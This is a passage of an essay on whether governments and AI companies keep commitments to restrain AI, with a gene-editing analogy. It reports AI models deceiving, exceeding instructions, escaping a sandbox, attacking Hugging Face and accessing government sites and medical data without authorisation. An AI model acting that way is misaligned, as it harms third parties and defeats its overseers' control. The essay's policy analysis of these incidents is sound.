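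During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the Trump administration, which calls AI "super intelligence", set up a regular dialogue with China on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed a risk-notification channel among his hopes for the next meeting in a speech on 11 November, along with an exchange of methods for testing large models. That suggests the channel was not yet working.

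Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

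This goes much further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but it is less clear what would break it. Governments could disagree about which operations are "major", and an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is still "involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its details also rest on one American minister's account on television, which is weaker evidence than matching summaries from both governments.

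Neither country has slowed its AI development because of these agreements. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centers. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. He is probably right, because the agreement does not limit the race to build better models.

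Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that systems which improve themselves without human direction would be a tipping point. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

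The four guardrails would mostly help governments see what developers are doing. None of them forbids a particular act, despite the talk of a line. Burnham promised that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. He will need American support, but Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

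### Delayed releases and halted training

Companies have given up more than governments. The best-known case is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

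OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But the sacrifice was temporary, because OpenAI said it would build later versions from the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market throughout, although Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

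OpenAI and other companies had held models back before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, then released it that November. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, but gave selected organizations access so they could fix flaws in their own. In both cases the company had finished the model and could keep using it.

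Halting development gives up more than delaying a release, because a company that only delays can still learn from the model and use it to build the next one. In March 2023 an open letter with thousands of signatures asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company did. OpenAI has since halted training twice on its own, first in July 2026, after disclosing a cyberattack by its AI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

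The next halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had first tightened security and cut off internet access during the training of frontier models.

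| Date | What happened | What the actor gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 | Early release | Full release nine months later |
| November 2024 | The United States and China affirmed human control of nuclear use | Nothing it was known to want | The statement stands |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public | Chosen organizations used it from the start |
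| July 2026 | OpenAI halted training | Development time | Training had resumed by September |
| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI halted training again | About four weeks of development | Resumed by 23 October |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue from a better model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI has stopped twice and stayed among the leading companies, so a later company cannot say that stopping is impossible. But the halts were short compared with the six-month lead in Gan's model, and each followed an incident that had already embarrassed OpenAI. They show that a company will stop to repair its own security, though they are poor evidence that it would stop for longer to preserve a shared limit.

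OpenAI's apparent motive also differs from the one in Paul's account, since a model that breaks out of its sandbox endangers the company that built it, whatever rivals do next. Concern for its reputation probably played a part too, because the company had just warned the federal agencies involved and faced pressure from lawmakers.

### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it within those limits. Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Both promises covered development as well as release, and neither depended on what rivals did.

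OpenAI and Anthropic later weakened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would consider delaying development if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

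A conditional promise is not necessarily worse than an unconditional one, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But each company judges its rivals for itself, with no shared test of what counts as a breach. Anthropic's condition also means that if every company believes another is ahead, none has a duty to slow down.

The wording also leaves room to dispute what a company has promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

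### Who paid for a broken promise?

Staff have imposed the clearest penalty. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He complained publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Losing him hurt OpenAI, which competes for a small number of researchers. Investors were less troubled. Five months later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

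Google faced even milder consequences. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a safety report at the same time, and in August sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Those commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could fine Google for breaking them.

Anthropic's retreat from its pledge did not drive customers away for long either. Seven months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson also saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. Users may not keep such promises, and share prices can fall for many reasons. Still, these users were threatening to punish a company for withholding a model that had failed its tests, by moving to one that had recently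 loosened its own pledge.

Other companies can see from the early record that a company can survive a pause, but that some of its customers resent it. Jackson expected Anthropic to be tempted to exploit the delay, and thought that Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division had strong incentives to rush out models despite safety concerns.

AI companies have faced more trouble over disclosed incidents than over broken promises, at least outside the United States. After OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". Trump agreed to share information with China on AI dangers but said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading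 China "by a lot". A president who thinks caution helps a rival is unlikely to punish a company for moving too fast.

Law may change this. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its business customers might care more about a court finding that it broke its own rules. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Developers are therefore safer rewriting a promise, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, than breaking it.

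The missing penalty matters most for developers that expect to win the race. In the illustration of a shared limit, the losses of standing (R) and partners (A) totaled 20. Without them, the gain needed to justify a breach would fall from 100 to 80 for a developer that will always need its rivals' restraint, and from 32.5 to 12.5 for one that probably won't need it for long.

### The audience

The public seems ready to support penalties. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

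But general worry about AI is hard to turn into a penalty for a particular company. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use the best chatbot at work, and can't easily tell which companies have changed their safety policies. Voters can punish politicians, but AI safety decides few elections. The polls on AI resemble the American surveys on the 1945 atomic bombings, in which growing disapproval proved shallow once people faced a hard choice. Nobody has asked the people polled about AI whether they would accept a worse product or a Chinese lead in exchange for a pause.

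Opinion abroad is less uniform. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. If a company broke a shared limit, its foreign customers might therefore react very differently across regions, as publics did in surveys about nuclear use.

Specialists are a more promising audience than the general public because they read the policies, can tell a broken promise from a revised one, and do work the companies need. Many AI researchers already warn about AI much as Paul's "reputation arbiters" warned about nuclear weapons. But the companies employ a large share of these researchers.

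### The gene-edited babies

Breaking a norm of restraint has brought a stronger penalty in biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too early to edit embryos for pregnancy, because mistakes could harm the child and pass to later generations. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade it.

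Within days, more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment, and the organizers of an international summit in Hong Kong called it irresponsible. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

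The restraint survived the breach, which is evidence against the idea that a single breach must end a convention. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy too, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025, seven years after the twins' birth, the only other such birth announced was a third child from the same Shenzhen experiment. Other scientists saw the person who broke the rule lose his job and his freedom, which made copying him less attractive. Quester hoped for the same result after a nuclear attack.

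Much of that success came from how little anyone stood to gain. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm before fertilization. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can select a healthy embryo without editing one. The scientist probably expected fame. China lost nothing by jailing him, and it improved its standing with foreign scientists when many were asking whether its rules were too lax.

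A government that punished its leading AI company for breaking a limit would give up tax revenue, military applications and perhaps its place in the race. It would also be punishing a company whose products its own ministries use. He Jiankui had no comparable protection. Chinese officials did not have to consider whether stopping him would benefit other countries, because no other country was racing to produce edited babies.

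Detection worked less well than the punishment. The scientist kept his project secret through the pregnancy, and several American researchers who knew of his plans did not report him to the authorities. The world found out when a journalist discovered his trial registration and he then announced the births himself. An AI company that trained a forbidden model would have more reason to stay silent, since it would gain from using the model rather than from being known as its maker.

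Growing commercial interest has also put pressure on the restraint on embryo editing. In May 2025 three associations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. That November the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up, had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its backers. The company says it will not try to produce a baby until research shows that the method is safe. If it reaches that point, American regulators will have to choose whether to keep forbidding a procedure that has a profitable use, a choice Chinese officials did not face in 2019.
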